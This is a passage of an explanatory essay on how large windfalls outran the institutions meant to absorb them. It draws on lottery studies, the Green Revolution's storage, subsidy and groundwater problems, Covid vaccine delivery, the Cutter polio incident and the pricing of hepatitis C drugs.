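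Swedish lotteries show how a windfall affects a household when its neighbors don't receive one. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared players who had the same chance of winning, for instance because they held the same number of tickets in the same draw. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), they found that winners' annual earnings from work fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize. Someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,100 less a year, which suggests that most people kept their jobs.

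Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, between 5 and 22 years after the draw, for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. Winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Another study of the Swedish lotteries found that winning didn't make adults live longer. That may be partly because Sweden provides health care to everyone, so the result might not hold in a country where a sick person needs money to see a doctor.

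Lottery winners in Florida did less well. In *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (2011), Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba linked about 35,000 winners of a state lottery game to bankruptcy records. They compared winners of $50,000 to $150,000 with winners of less than $10,000, since luck decides how much a winner gets. The big winners were half as likely to go bankrupt in the first two years but more likely to in the next three, and by the end of the fifth year the two groups had filed for bankruptcy about equally often. The typical big prize was enough to pay off all the unsecured debts of a typical bankrupt winner, but the big winners who went bankrupt had about as much debt as the small winners who did, and no more assets.

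Only about 5 percent of the Florida lottery winners went bankrupt within five years, and the study contains little information about how the rest used their money. It does show that a single payment may only postpone bankruptcy for people who were already heading for it.

### Why households often do better than governments

A family that wastes its own money bears the loss, but a mayor can waste or steal public money at residents' expense, and a larger budget makes the loss harder to notice. Families can also save most of the money they don't need yet, while a government may lose what it hasn't spent by a deadline, or see rival groups take it, as in Tornell and Lane's voracity model. Families buy food, animals and metal roofs, which someone nearby already sells. Governments often want things that haven't been built yet, so they first have to design them, invite bids and get permits.

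The contrast also comes partly from how the studies measured success. The researchers in Kenya counted higher consumption as success, while Becker and colleagues asked whether regions grew faster. A European region that spent its aid on better food and housing for one year might have looked like a failure. Households also can't replace governments as recipients of every windfall, because payments of $1,000 per family can't fund a national power grid unless someone pools the money.

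### Why small windfalls can mislead

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect effects on prices, which most small experiments miss. It found very low inflation, which is the best evidence that these effects can be small. But the program cost little more than $10 million, and the villages used the same currency as the rest of Kenya, so foreign money spent there could hardly affect the exchange rate. A national windfall equal to 15 percent of GDP could raise the exchange rate enough to hurt exporters throughout the country.

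Small effects on work also matter more when everyone receives money. If every worker in a country received a windfall worth two years' earnings and responded as the Swedish winners did, total earnings would fall by about 2 percent. That drop is modest, but employers would compete for the remaining labor, which doesn't happen when one winner cuts back.

Small-scale studies can also make windfalls look less useful than they are. A town can use extra royalties to improve its clinic, but not to found a medical school. A national government can found one, and may later have enough doctors for every clinic.

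Outside bodies also oversee local governments. Brazil's federal auditors can inspect a town because its mayor doesn't control their budget or their jobs, and the European Commission can withhold payment from Croatia. When a national government receives oil money directly, its own ministers may appoint the auditors. The Brazilian studies found more corruption even with outside inspectors, so they may understate the corruption that occurs without such inspectors.

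## How the Green Revolution's harvests outran transport, storage and policy

In the late 1960s, farmers in parts of Asia began to harvest much more wheat and rice than their countries could move, store or sell, in what journalists called the Green Revolution. This windfall came as goods instead of money, and unlike a cash experiment in a few hundred villages, it was large enough to congest railways and upset national budgets. In his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), the plant breeder Norman Borlaug reported that India's wheat harvest rose from 12.3 million tons in 1965, then a record, to 20.0 million in 1970, while Pakistan's rose from 4.6 million to 8.4 million.

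### The seeds and what they needed

Traditional wheat is tall. If a farmer gives it a lot of fertilizer, the head of grain becomes heavy and the plant falls over. Borlaug's team in Mexico crossed its wheat with a very short Japanese variety, and the offspring had short, stiff straw that could carry a heavier head. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did much the same for rice. An extra kilo of nitrogen fertilizer produced 20 to 25 extra kilos of grain with the new wheat, compared with about 10 with the old.

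The seeds did little on their own. They needed fertilizer, which brings a poor return if the field dries out, so farmers also needed irrigation. Farmers had to buy the fertilizer months before they could sell the crop, so many needed credit. Borrowing is dangerous if prices may collapse when everyone's bigger harvest reaches the market at once. The campaign that Borlaug and others brought from Mexico therefore included loans, supplies and a government promise of a fair price.

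The new wheat seed spread quickly in India, which imported 250 tons for trials in 1965 and 18,000 tons the next year. By the 1969–70 season, farmers had planted it on 35 percent of the country's wheat land. The irrigation and trained scientists that supported the new wheat had taken much longer to develop. India already had more than 10 million hectares under canal irrigation in 1961, and Borlaug estimated that a country without trained agricultural scientists would need 18 to 25 years to produce enough of them. Farmers without irrigation gained little at first. In 1968, a quarter of India's districts, most of them irrigated, used about 80 percent of the country's fertilizer.

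### Rice at the railway stations

At a 1970 conference of American agricultural economists, the economist Walter Falcon divided the Green Revolution into three generations, as Harwood recounts in *Short-term gains with long-term losses in agricultural development*. The first was growth in production, which Falcon considered a qualified success. The second was problems with transport, marketing and prices, and the third was unemployment and inequality between people and regions.

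Larger harvests strained transport because farm families eat part of what they grow. Suppose a family harvests 10 sacks, eats 8 and sells 2. If the harvest rises to 15 sacks and the family eats 9, it sells 6. Production has risen by half, but the railway has to carry three times as much grain. Falcon found that sales had risen much more than production in the regions with the new seeds.

In Sind, in the south of what was then West Pakistan, the rice harvest overwhelmed the railways in 1969. At Larkhana station, about 2,000 tons of milled rice waited for the hundred wagons needed to move it to Karachi, and more than half lay in the open, where birds, rats or the first rain could spoil it. The mills were full as well. Their owners had money tied up in rice they couldn't ship, so they couldn't easily buy more from farmers. The price farmers received therefore fell substantially, and people blamed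 the millers.

Trucks could have carried some of the rice, but the government had banned them from taking it to the port. Inspectors graded rice where it was loaded and then sealed the rail wagon, so that nobody could swap good rice for bad on the way. Trucks could not be sealed, and nobody graded rice at the port. Officials also worried that truck drivers would smuggle the rice. Only after farmers had come close to revolt did the government relent and find more wagons. The quality check had become a bottleneck once the harvest grew, but the government could relax it without building anything, unlike the bottleneck at the port of Lagos.

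Falcon thought governments had prepared so little because events moved quickly and officials were preoccupied with production and could deal with only a few issues at a time. Policy makers generally acted after a crisis had begun, though they had received some warning. Time's *The Third World* reported that in 1969 the economist Clifton Wharton wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the revolution had "caught many unawares" and called for long-range planning so that it would bring abundance rather than a host of new problems.

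Harwood goes further and argues that the promoters chose to ignore problems they could have foreseen. Economists already understood marketing, and some people had worried about the social and environmental effects of intensive farming since the 1920s. Borlaug later said of the early years, "I wasn't worried a damn bit about equity at that point." He wanted yields large enough to shock people into changing how they farmed. Harwood shows convincingly that the problems were predictable in general, but it was harder to predict which stations would fill up. Wharton's warning also appeared in the same year that rice filled the stations in Sind, too late for anyone to build much.

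### Where India put the 1968 harvest

India had the same problem with wheat a year earlier, and the two main accounts seem to conflict. According to Time, scores of village schools in northern India closed for two months in 1968 because the authorities needed the buildings to store wheat. Borlaug acknowledged an extreme shortage of storage but said the government improvised satisfactorily and lost very little grain.

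Both accounts can be true, since filling a school with wheat is improvisation. Borlaug had reasons to present the harvest as a success, and he gave no figure for the losses. Even if he was right, counting only spoiled grain leaves out the two months of lessons the children missed. India greatly expanded its warehouses over the following two years, partly because farmers and newspapers complained.

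West Pakistan did worse. It had no grain elevators, the tall silos that keep grain dry, and Time reported that rodents, insects, thieves and smugglers took as much as 20 percent of the crop. People presumably still ate the stolen and smuggled grain, and Time didn't say how much was lost this way before the boom. Even with these losses, the country as a whole was much better off with the larger harvest. If it did lose a fifth of its 1970 wheat, it still had 6.7 million tons left, compared with the 4.6 million it harvested in 1965.

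Harvested wheat also needed threshing before the monsoon, and bullocks treading on the stalks were too slow for the larger crop. Without any national plan, small village workshops made and sold hundreds of thousands of simple threshing machines within three years. The machines freed the bullocks to prepare fields for the summer crop sooner. Planting late could cut a farmer's annual grain harvest from 12 tons per hectare to 7.

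Storing grain didn't ensure that hungry people could buy it. In October 1969, planners at the Food and Agriculture Organization, a United Nations agency, expected the next big problem to be unemployed people with no money for food, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *its a revolution all right*. Ten years later, India's government held 16 million tons of surplus grain, although grain consumption per person had been lower in 1975–77 than in the early 1960s, according to Weltagrarbericht's *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report*, part of an international assessment of agricultural research. The two figures are from different years, and it is sensible for a government to keep some grain in reserve for droughts, but 16 million tons was more than India's entire wheat crop in 1965.

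### Prices and subsidies that outlived their purpose

West Pakistan's government had guaranteed farmers a wheat price almost double the world price at the official exchange rate. A high price made sense while farmers needed a reason to try unfamiliar and expensive methods. After yields rose, farmers could have accepted less. If a field produces twice as much wheat and the price falls by a quarter, the farmer's revenue still rises by half. But the guarantee stayed, and in 1968 supporting the price tied up more than $100 million of public money. Farmers also began planting wheat on land where they had grown cotton, the country's main export crop.

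The government cut the price by about 12 percent but soon restored it. Supporters of the higher price warned that a cut would end the Green Revolution. They argued more convincingly that farmers in dry areas, who couldn't use the new seeds, would lose income. Yet a high price was a poor way to help small farmers, because the biggest farms sold the most grain. By Falcon's rough calculation for India and Pakistan, only about $1 of every $10 transferred through price supports reached small farmers. Nearly a third of farmers in those two countries and Indonesia bought more grain than they sold, so a high price made them poorer.

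India's subsidies for fertilizer, electricity and credit followed a similar course. Hazell (2010), in *Rice in the Global Economy*, reports estimates by Fan and colleagues of how much each extra rupee of public spending added to farm output, measured in rupees:

| Public spending | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer subsidies | 2.41 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Credit subsidies | 3.86 | 1.68 | 5.20 | 0.89 |
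| Electricity subsidies | 1.18 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Roads | 8.79 | 3.80 | 3.03 | 3.17 |
| Agricultural research | 3.12 | 5.90 | 6.95 | 6.93 |

By the 1990s all three subsidies cost more than they produced, while research returned almost seven rupees for each one spent. The individual figures are too erratic to be precise, but the gap between research and subsidies in that decade is large. Hazell concludes that the subsidies were useful at first and that the government should have planned better for ending them. Any plan would have met resistance, since by then millions of farmers had arranged their work around cheap fertilizer and electricity.

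### Groundwater and pests

Tube-wells, narrow drilled wells with a pump, helped farmers water their fields when they chose instead of waiting for rain or canal water. Indian farmers sank about 70,000 of them in the 1969–70 season. Borlaug counted the wells among the revolution's benefits, and they did benefit farmers in 1970.

The same wells have since drawn down the water beneath them. Groundwater pumping in the Indian subcontinent rose from less than 20 cubic kilometers a year in the 1950s to more than 250 by the early 2000s. By then, users in the Indian states of Punjab, Haryana, Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu were overdrawing more than a fifth of the aquifers, and water levels were falling. Hazell blames subsidies that made heavy use of water and chemicals too cheap, as well as weak regulation. Farmers also have little reason to save water that their neighbors can pump out. Tornell and Lane's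 rival groups had the same reason to take public money before others did.

Unlike rice at a railway station, a falling water table didn't force anyone to act. Farmers could keep drilling deeper for years, though each new well made the problem worse for everyone else. Fan and colleagues' estimates leave out this damage because farm output includes the crops grown with the water but not the loss of the water. The true return on cheap electricity for pumps was therefore probably lower than the figures in the table.

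Pests spread more quickly because many of the first high-yielding varieties had little resistance to important pests, and farmers planted large adjoining areas with similar plants, often several times a year. Farmers sprayed on fixed dates whether or not they saw insects. This also killed the pests' natural predators, so the pests came back and farmers sprayed more. In rice, the cost of spraying to farmers' health eventually exceeded the economic benefit of controlling the pests, according to a study by Rola and Pingali that Hazell cites. Borlaug denied that the Mexican wheat had low resistance and said it resisted a wider range of diseases than the Indian wheat it replaced.

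### Who gained

Many researchers thought the new seeds made rural incomes less equal. *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (Freebairn, 1995) reviewed 307 studies. Forty percent reported that income inequality had risen in the regions using the seeds, 12 percent reported that it had stayed the same or fallen, and 48 percent reached no conclusion. Among the studies that reached a conclusion, about three in four found more inequality.

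That count gives a vague general essay as much weight as a careful survey, even though detailed local studies gave the most favorable results and broad essays the least. Hazell also points out that Freebairn's review left out studies that returned to the same villages years later. One of these, Hazell and Ramasamy's *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, found that small farmers adopted the seeds later than large farmers, but that they and landless laborers eventually gained as much as large farmers in proportion to their incomes. Hazell is defending his own research, and Freebairn found no sign that later studies were more favorable than early ones. But revisiting the same village is a better way to see whether small farmers catch up than comparing studies of different places.

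Falcon feared that large farmers in Pakistan would use their profits to buy land and tractors and turn their tenants into hired laborers. But Chaudhry (1982), in *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes*, concluded that the gaps between small and large farms, and between richer and poorer farming regions, had narrowed there.

The evidence that some regions fell behind is stronger for India. Suppose a farmer without irrigation sells one ton of wheat for 100. If larger harvests elsewhere push the price down to 80, this farmer loses a fifth of that income, while an irrigated farmer who now sells two tons gets 160. A broad assessment that Mantell reported on for SciDev.Net found that some farmers did lose income this way. More than a million workers from India's eastern states traveled to Punjab and Haryana each year for seasonal work, which spread some of the gains, but regional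 inequality still widened.

Poor people who bought their food gained from lower prices, though this took time. Ravallion and Datt, whom Hazell cites, estimated that a 1 percent rise in farm output per hectare in India reduced poverty by 0.4 percent in the short run and 1.9 percent in the long run, as food became cheaper and wages rose. But Indian farmers planted wheat and rice where they had grown lentils and other pulses, and people ate fewer pulses because the price went up.

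### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Governments would have avoided some of these problems by holding back the seeds until they had enough wagons and warehouses, and rules for pumping water. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) provides the best estimate of the losses such a delay would have caused.

Gollin and colleagues used the fact that breeders improved different crops at different times. High-yielding wheat and rice reached developing countries in 1965, and maize soon afterward, but most improved beans, barley and millet came around 1980 or later. They compared each crop's yields before and after its first improved variety was released with the yields of crops in the same country that had no new varieties yet. The effects of weather, wars or better roads that affected all crops alike would cancel out. Before the release dates, yields of the two groups moved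 together. Ten years after a release, the improved crop's yield was 9 percent higher relative to the others, and after forty years it was 75 percent higher.

The next step was to estimate how much each country stood to gain, based on what it grew before 1965. If crop k supplied a share s of a country's food output and the new varieties multiplied its yield by a, the predicted increase in overall yields was

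GR = sum over all crops of (s × a).

Suppose new varieties raise wheat yields by 80 percent and millet yields by 10 percent. A country that grew 60 percent wheat and 40 percent millet has a predicted gain of 52 percent, since 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 1.52. A country with 10 percent wheat and 90 percent millet has a predicted gain of only 17 percent. Gollin and colleagues then tested whether countries with larger predicted gains grew richer, allowing for how many of their people worked in farming.

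"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" found that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 percent across 90 developing countries between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, GDP per head in those countries would have been 17 percent lower in 2010, and the lost output would have totaled about $83 trillion. The effect is so large partly because higher yields let people leave farming for more productive work. Families also had fewer children, which accounts for about a fifth of the gain in income.

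The estimate for yields is more reliable than the one for income. Several Asian countries that depended on rice and wheat also grew quickly after 1965 because of trade, schooling and industry. Gollin and colleagues show that countries specializing in wheat, rice and maize had not been pulling ahead before 1965, but that doesn't rule out other changes afterward. GDP also doesn't subtract the groundwater that farmers used up. Gollin and colleagues attach considerable uncertainty to a larger claim, that incomes might be half their present level without the Green Revolution.

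Even if the true loss from delay were half the estimate, it would far outweigh some spoiled rice and a few months of closed schools. This supports Borlaug's practice of giving farmers the best variety available each year instead of waiting for a perfect one. It doesn't justify neglecting transport, storage and policy, because most preparation required no delay. Pakistan could have allowed trucks into the port before the 1969 harvest, and India could have limited groundwater pumping while the seeds were spreading.

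The slow rise in yields after each new variety was released also shows that the Green Revolution was abrupt only in certain places. One of Falcon's colleagues suggested calling it the Green Evolution. Most countries had decades to adjust to the larger crops, while districts with good irrigation had to do so within two or three harvests.

### Whether the food would have come anyway

In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint*, Stone (2023) doubts that the new seeds produced any extra food. In his account, India imported wheat in the 1960s because its government had favored industry and export crops, and because America offered cheap grain. After 1967 the government paid more for wheat, so farmers planted more of it and less of other crops. Total grain production only returned to its earlier growth rate after the 1965–67 drought, and by the mid-1970s India was importing food again.

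Some early figures support him. Between 1964–65 and about 1969, India's wheat output rose by 50 percent, but wheat was only 22 percent of its grain, and total grain output grew by just 2.5 percent a year. Output of crops other than food grains was 9 percent lower in 1968–69 than four years earlier. However, the 1964–65 harvest was a record, so growth measured from that year looks slow.

Higher prices and more land can't explain the whole wheat boom. The area under wheat grew by 20 percent and output by 50 percent, so each hectare produced about 25 percent more. Higher prices could have contributed to that increase by encouraging farmers to buy fertilizer. But India's wheat price can't explain why yields of many crops rose in dozens of countries after new varieties of each crop were released. Stone's argument points to a possible weakness in Gollin and colleagues' comparison. If farmers moved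 water and fertilizer from beans to wheat, bean yields would fall and the new wheat would look better than it was.

The seeds may also have made a difference even though the growth rate didn't change, because the earlier sources of growth might have run out. Hazell notes that yields were already rising before the new seeds because irrigation and fertilizer were spreading. India could have kept increasing the fertilizer on its old wheat, but by Borlaug's figures another ton of grain would have taken about 100 kilos of nitrogen, compared with 40 to 50 for the new varieties.

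Stone is more persuasive about dependence on imports. Indian farmers used 8 kilos of fertilizer per ton of food in 1965 and 44 kilos in 1980, and in 2022 the country spent $17.3 billion on imported fertilizer. India had replaced its need for foreign wheat with a need for foreign fertilizer, so calling the result self-sufficiency is misleading.

### Which institutions adapted

People and institutions that could profit from a shortage, or that faced public anger over one, adapted within a few years. Village workshops sold threshers, farmers dug wells, and India's government built warehouses. The first new rice and wheat often sold for 20 percent less than local varieties because consumers disliked how the rice looked and how the wheat baked. Within a few years, breeders were also introducing varieties that people preferred.

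The new income helped bring about some of these changes. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, call this income a powerful source of demand for institutional change, and Borlaug described Indian villagers who demanded better roads and schools and were beginning to get them. But prosperous farmers had no similar reason to demand limits on pumping or lower wheat prices, and they had more money and influence to oppose them.

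Price supports, subsidies and groundwater rules therefore changed slowly or not at all. Reforming them meant taking something away from people who relied on it, while the benefits would go mostly to taxpayers, city workers or future farmers. Governments were no better at sharing gains between regions. The new seeds had done much more for West Pakistan than for the poorer East, and in 1970 Falcon warned that the income gap between them threatened to tear the country apart. East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh after a war the following year, for reasons that went far beyond farming.

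## Vaccines and breakthrough drugs that outran delivery and budgets

Researchers began work on Covid vaccines in January 2020, and the first patient outside a trial received a dose on December 8 that year. No earlier vaccine had been developed so quickly. Before a vaccine could protect people, it had to be tested, approved, manufactured, allocated between countries, delivered to clinics and accepted by the public. Governments put most of their early effort into the first three steps, and the later ones then became the bottleneck. The finished doses could not be stored for long.

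### Steps run side by side

A company normally tests a vaccine on a few people, then on progressively larger groups, up to thousands, and builds a full-size factory only after the vaccine has proved safe and effective. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) puts the resulting delay between approval and mass vaccination at six months or more.

Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine program, ran many of these steps at the same time. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, companies combined or overlapped trial phases, did some animal studies during human trials, and started large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government took on much of the financial risk and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. It backed six vaccines based on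 several technologies, and two had authorization by late January 2021.

The companies kept the main safety checks. All six gathered safety data from a small number of people before starting large trials, and regulators authorized the first two vaccines after about two months of monitoring volunteers for side effects. Covid's rapid spread also helped, because within months enough volunteers had caught it to show how well the vaccines worked. Researchers can't get results this quickly for a slow disease, which will also limit how fast they can test drugs designed with AI.

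Manufacturing was harder to speed up. Some supplies that used to arrive within a week took 4 to 12 weeks, and officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people to check quality at two factories that hadn't yet hired enough staff. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had promised for the end of March.

### What early capacity was worth

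Castillo and colleagues assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month. This is twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost GDP because it also allows for damage to health and schooling. They then calculated how much of this loss different amounts of vaccine capacity would prevent over two years.

| Capacity (billion courses a year) | Benefit ($ trillion) | Months to vaccinate 70% of people in rich countries | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
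|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 31.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 11.5 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

Capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth about $5,800 per course, while governments were paying between $6 and $40. Even the fifth billion was worth about $900 per course. Castillo and colleagues expected half of the capacity for 3 billion courses to be ready in January 2021 and half in April, and having all of it in January would have added $1.3 trillion. On their assumptions, the world was losing about $13 billion every nine or ten hours, as much as the American government had committed in total.

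A manufacturer has little reason to build so much capacity, because it earns the same for a course delivered late. Suppose a government orders 100 million courses. A factory that makes 50 million a year fills the order in two years, and one four times as large fills it in six months. Both bring in the same revenue, but the smaller factory costs less. Castillo and colleagues therefore advised governments to pay for capacity, not only for a number of courses. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) added that buyers should carry most of the risk that a vaccine fails.

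The United States and Britain paid for new capacity. The European Union, Canada and Japan relied on companies' promises to use their "best efforts", according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *Why States should invest in vaccine capacity*. The type of contract also affects other countries, because a government that buys priority access makes others wait longer for doses, while paying for an extra factory can shorten the wait for everyone.

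The estimates rest on a model in which each unit of capacity includes the transport and medical staff needed to give the vaccine, and the world uses all of its capacity until 70 percent of people are vaccinated. A factory without that transport and staff is worth much less.

### Doses waiting for nurses

At first, the United States shipped COVID-19 vaccines faster than it administered them. By December 28, 2020, the federal government had shipped 11.4 million doses, and 2.1 million people had received one, according to the CDC's online tracker, *COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States*. A week later, Advisory Board (2021) reported that 4.8 million people had received a first dose out of more than 17 million shipped. The share of doses administered had risen from 19 to 28 percent, but the number of unused doses had also grown, from about 9 million to more than 12 million.

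Some doses in this backlog had already been given but not yet reported, because clinics had up to three days to report each one. Others were being held for a nursing-home program that had barely begun. But staff and money were also short. CBS News' *The COVID vaccine rollout is falling millions of doses short. Here's why* described exhausted local health workers, two holidays, three snowstorms and confusion over consent forms in nursing homes. The federal government had given local authorities $480 million for flu and Covid vaccinations, less than 4 percent of the sum it had committed to developing, making and distributing the vaccines.

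States also disagreed about whether to prioritize speed or fairness. New York's governor threatened fines of up to $1 million for clinics that vaccinated people out of turn. Texas told clinics to vaccinate anyone willing, even if some frontline health workers were still waiting. Delay was harmful because infections were near their winter peak. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, said the country was largely missing its chance to reduce deaths in January, according to Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020).

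Israel started vaccinating much faster. By December 31 it had given 11 doses per 100 people, compared with 0.8 in the United States a day earlier, according to *Israel's rapid rollout of vaccinations for COVID-19* (Rosen, Waitzberg and Israeli, 2021). Daily vaccinations rose from about 8,000 on December 20 to more than 150,000 nine days later. *The Israeli health system's rapid responses during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that over half the population had received at least one dose by the end of February.

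Every permanent resident of Israel can join one of four national health plans, which employ their own nurses, keep electronic records and run flu vaccinations every year. In the autumn the plans had already rented large halls for flu shots. They could therefore book hundreds of thousands of appointments and send doses to more than 400 sites. The priority rules were also simple, with everyone aged 60 or over eligible from the start.

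Rosen and colleagues list twelve reasons for Israel's success, but one country's experience can't show how much each mattered. Israel is also small enough that one warehouse could hold its entire stock of the Pfizer vaccine, and its orders were a tiny share of world supply. The speed came with some loss of control, and some sites gave doses to staff members' relatives or to members of influential unions. Uptake was also much lower in Arab towns.

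### Donations close to expiry

Poorer countries first had to wait for doses. COVAX, a program led by the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF and two vaccine organizations, set out to supply countries fairly, including 92 that needed help to pay. But rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply, and India kept doses that COVAX had expected to receive from an Indian manufacturer. COVAX estimated that the manufacturer's vaccines, 80 percent of them originally meant for the program, prevented 3.6 million deaths in India in 2021, according to Health Policy Watch.

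Manufacturers had produced 11 billion doses by the end of that year. The limit on vaccination was now how many doses health systems in developing countries could handle, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*. Rich countries were also giving away doses they no longer needed, and many arrived at once.

In December 2021 alone, poorer countries refused more than 100 million COVAX doses, mainly because the doses would soon expire, according to Reuters' *Poor states refuse to accept 100M near expiry COVID-19 jabs* (2022). Several countries refused some of the same doses, so the total may count them more than once. UNICEF believed that 15.5 million of the refused doses had been destroyed. About 90 countries had 681 million doses in storage, though many had just arrived and were months from expiring.

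AstraZeneca's vaccine caused most of the trouble because it lasted only six months from bottling. Guarascio and Rigby (2022), in *Short AstraZeneca shelf life complicates COVID vaccine rollout to world's poorest*, reported that quality checks could take months, and that choosing a country and satisfying the donor took more time. African countries thought they needed at least two and a half months to give out a shipment. On January 30, 2022, Benin received 80,400 doses that expired on February 28. *Vaccines wasted as Africa waits* (Shepherd) reported that up to a million doses expired in Nigeria, where they had arrived with four to six weeks left.

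A longer approved shelf life might have recovered some of the lost time without new clinics or refrigerators. The WHO had approved a nine-month shelf life for AstraZeneca vaccine made by the Serum Institute of India. AstraZeneca hadn't applied for the same extension for vaccine made elsewhere, saying it first had to collect data from factories around the world.

Money for delivery also came late, after the first vaccines had arrived, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which was commissioned by the organizations that ran COVAX. By the end of 2021, countries had used only a small part of the money COVAX had set aside for them. Itad's *Lessons from COVAX* (2026), by another of the evaluators, concludes that paying for delivery is as important as paying for supply.

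In mid-December 2021, Gavi, one of the organizations behind COVAX, put vaccine waste at only 0.3 percent of delivered doses. But by the time COVAX closed in 2023, 9 percent of its doses had gone unused before reaching any country. Philstar (2025) reported that government auditors in the Philippines had counted 68 million wasted doses in that country's own program, 83 percent of them due to expiry.

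It was reasonable to buy extra doses as insurance, even though some were wasted, because nobody knew in 2021 how many boosters people would need. A spare dose costs a few dollars, and people can die if there are too few. When demand fell, COVAX persuaded manufacturers to cut its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. Some of the people RTI International interviewed worried that manufacturers would trust a similar buyer less next time.

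By then, many people no longer wanted the vaccine. RTI International found hesitancy and misinformation in every country it studied closely. In the 92 countries that COVAX helped pay for vaccines, the share of people who had completed a first course rose from 28 percent in January 2022 to 52 percent in November, after many of the deadliest waves had passed. In several countries, the campaign also drew staff and attention away from routine vaccinations.

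### Deaths averted and deaths missed

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccines had prevented in 185 countries, excluding China, by December 8, 2021. They fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. Vaccination prevented an estimated 14.4 million deaths based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year.

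Both figures assume that the virus would have spread at the same rate without vaccines. Governments would probably have kept more restrictions, and people would have been more careful, so the vaccines may have saved fewer lives than the model's estimate. But those restrictions would also have done serious harm, which the vaccines helped people avoid.

COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20 percent of people in the countries it supported by the end of 2021, and the WHO aimed for 40 percent in every country. Watson and colleagues estimated that meeting the first target would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, and meeting the second another 599,300. In the poorest countries, meeting the WHO target would have raised the number of lives saved from about 180,000 to 380,000.

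These numbers are surprisingly small next to 19.8 million, partly because the targets were modest compared with the 69 percent of people that rich countries had fully vaccinated. Watson and colleagues also scaled up each country's actual rollout without starting it earlier, and earlier doses would have saved more people. But the calculation also adds doses without taking any from elsewhere. In early 2021, a dose sent abroad might have come from an elderly person in Europe, so deaths there would have offset some of the lives saved by sharing.

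### The Cutter incident

Speed can also let a dangerous product through, as happened with the first polio vaccine. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine was safe and effective, and the American government licensed it within hours. Manufacturers made the vaccine by inactivating polio virus with formaldehyde, but some lots from Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved companies, still contained live virus. Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27, according to DocsTeach, an educational website.

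By then, health workers had given about 120,000 contaminated doses, mostly to young schoolchildren. The virus also spread to their families. At least 220,000 people were exposed, 164 were severely paralyzed and 10 died, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Idaho usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June. That year it had 88, and the vaccine accounted for 84 of them.

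Cutter had followed the official guidelines, and its lots had passed the recommended tests. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book by vaccine scientist Paul Offit, lists several causes. The manufacturers didn't fully understand how to inactivate the virus, one of the strains was extremely dangerous, and a seemingly minor change of filter had large effects. The tests were also poor at detecting small amounts of live virus.

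A bad lot can pass inspection if the laboratory tests too few doses. Suppose 1 dose in 100 contains live virus. A laboratory that tests 10 doses will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and if a lot of 100,000 doses passes, about 1,000 people will receive live virus. The laboratory would have to test about 230 doses to have a 90 percent chance of catching the problem. The clinical trial had shown that properly made vaccine worked, but the factories' output wasn't checked adequately afterward.

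Federal officials suspended the campaign, tightened the tests and resumed vaccination within weeks. The number of government staff checking vaccines rose from about 10 to about 150 by the following year. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* traces modern American rules for vaccine manufacturing to the incident.

After the incident, a jury found that Cutter hadn't been negligent but still had to pay, because it had sold a vaccine that caused the disease it was supposed to prevent. Offit argues that this precedent nearly destroyed the American vaccine industry, until the government created a compensation program that handles claims before they reach court.

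Even with the Cutter deaths, the vaccine did far more good than harm. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. Officials needed only weeks to improve the tests, so they could probably have prevented most of the harm and kept most of the benefit.

### Hepatitis C and the subscription

In December 2013, American regulators approved sofosbuvir, a pill for hepatitis C, a virus that slowly scars the liver. Taken with other drugs, it cured more than 90 percent of most groups of patients within about three months. Pharmacies already supplied pills, so delivery was easy, but the price was $84,000 a course. About 700,000 people with hepatitis C had Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Treating them all at that price would have cost nearly $59 billion, more than Medicaid spent on all drugs in a year.

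State Medicaid programs therefore rationed the cure. Barua and colleagues found in 2015 that about three quarters of the 42 states with known rules paid only for patients with advanced liver scarring, and half required a period without drugs or alcohol. A Senate investigation found that Medicaid spent $1.3 billion on sofosbuvir in 2014, before discounts, and treated less than 2.4 percent of infected members. States could ration because the disease usually takes decades to become dangerous. But patients who waited could infect others, and existing scarring did not always heal.

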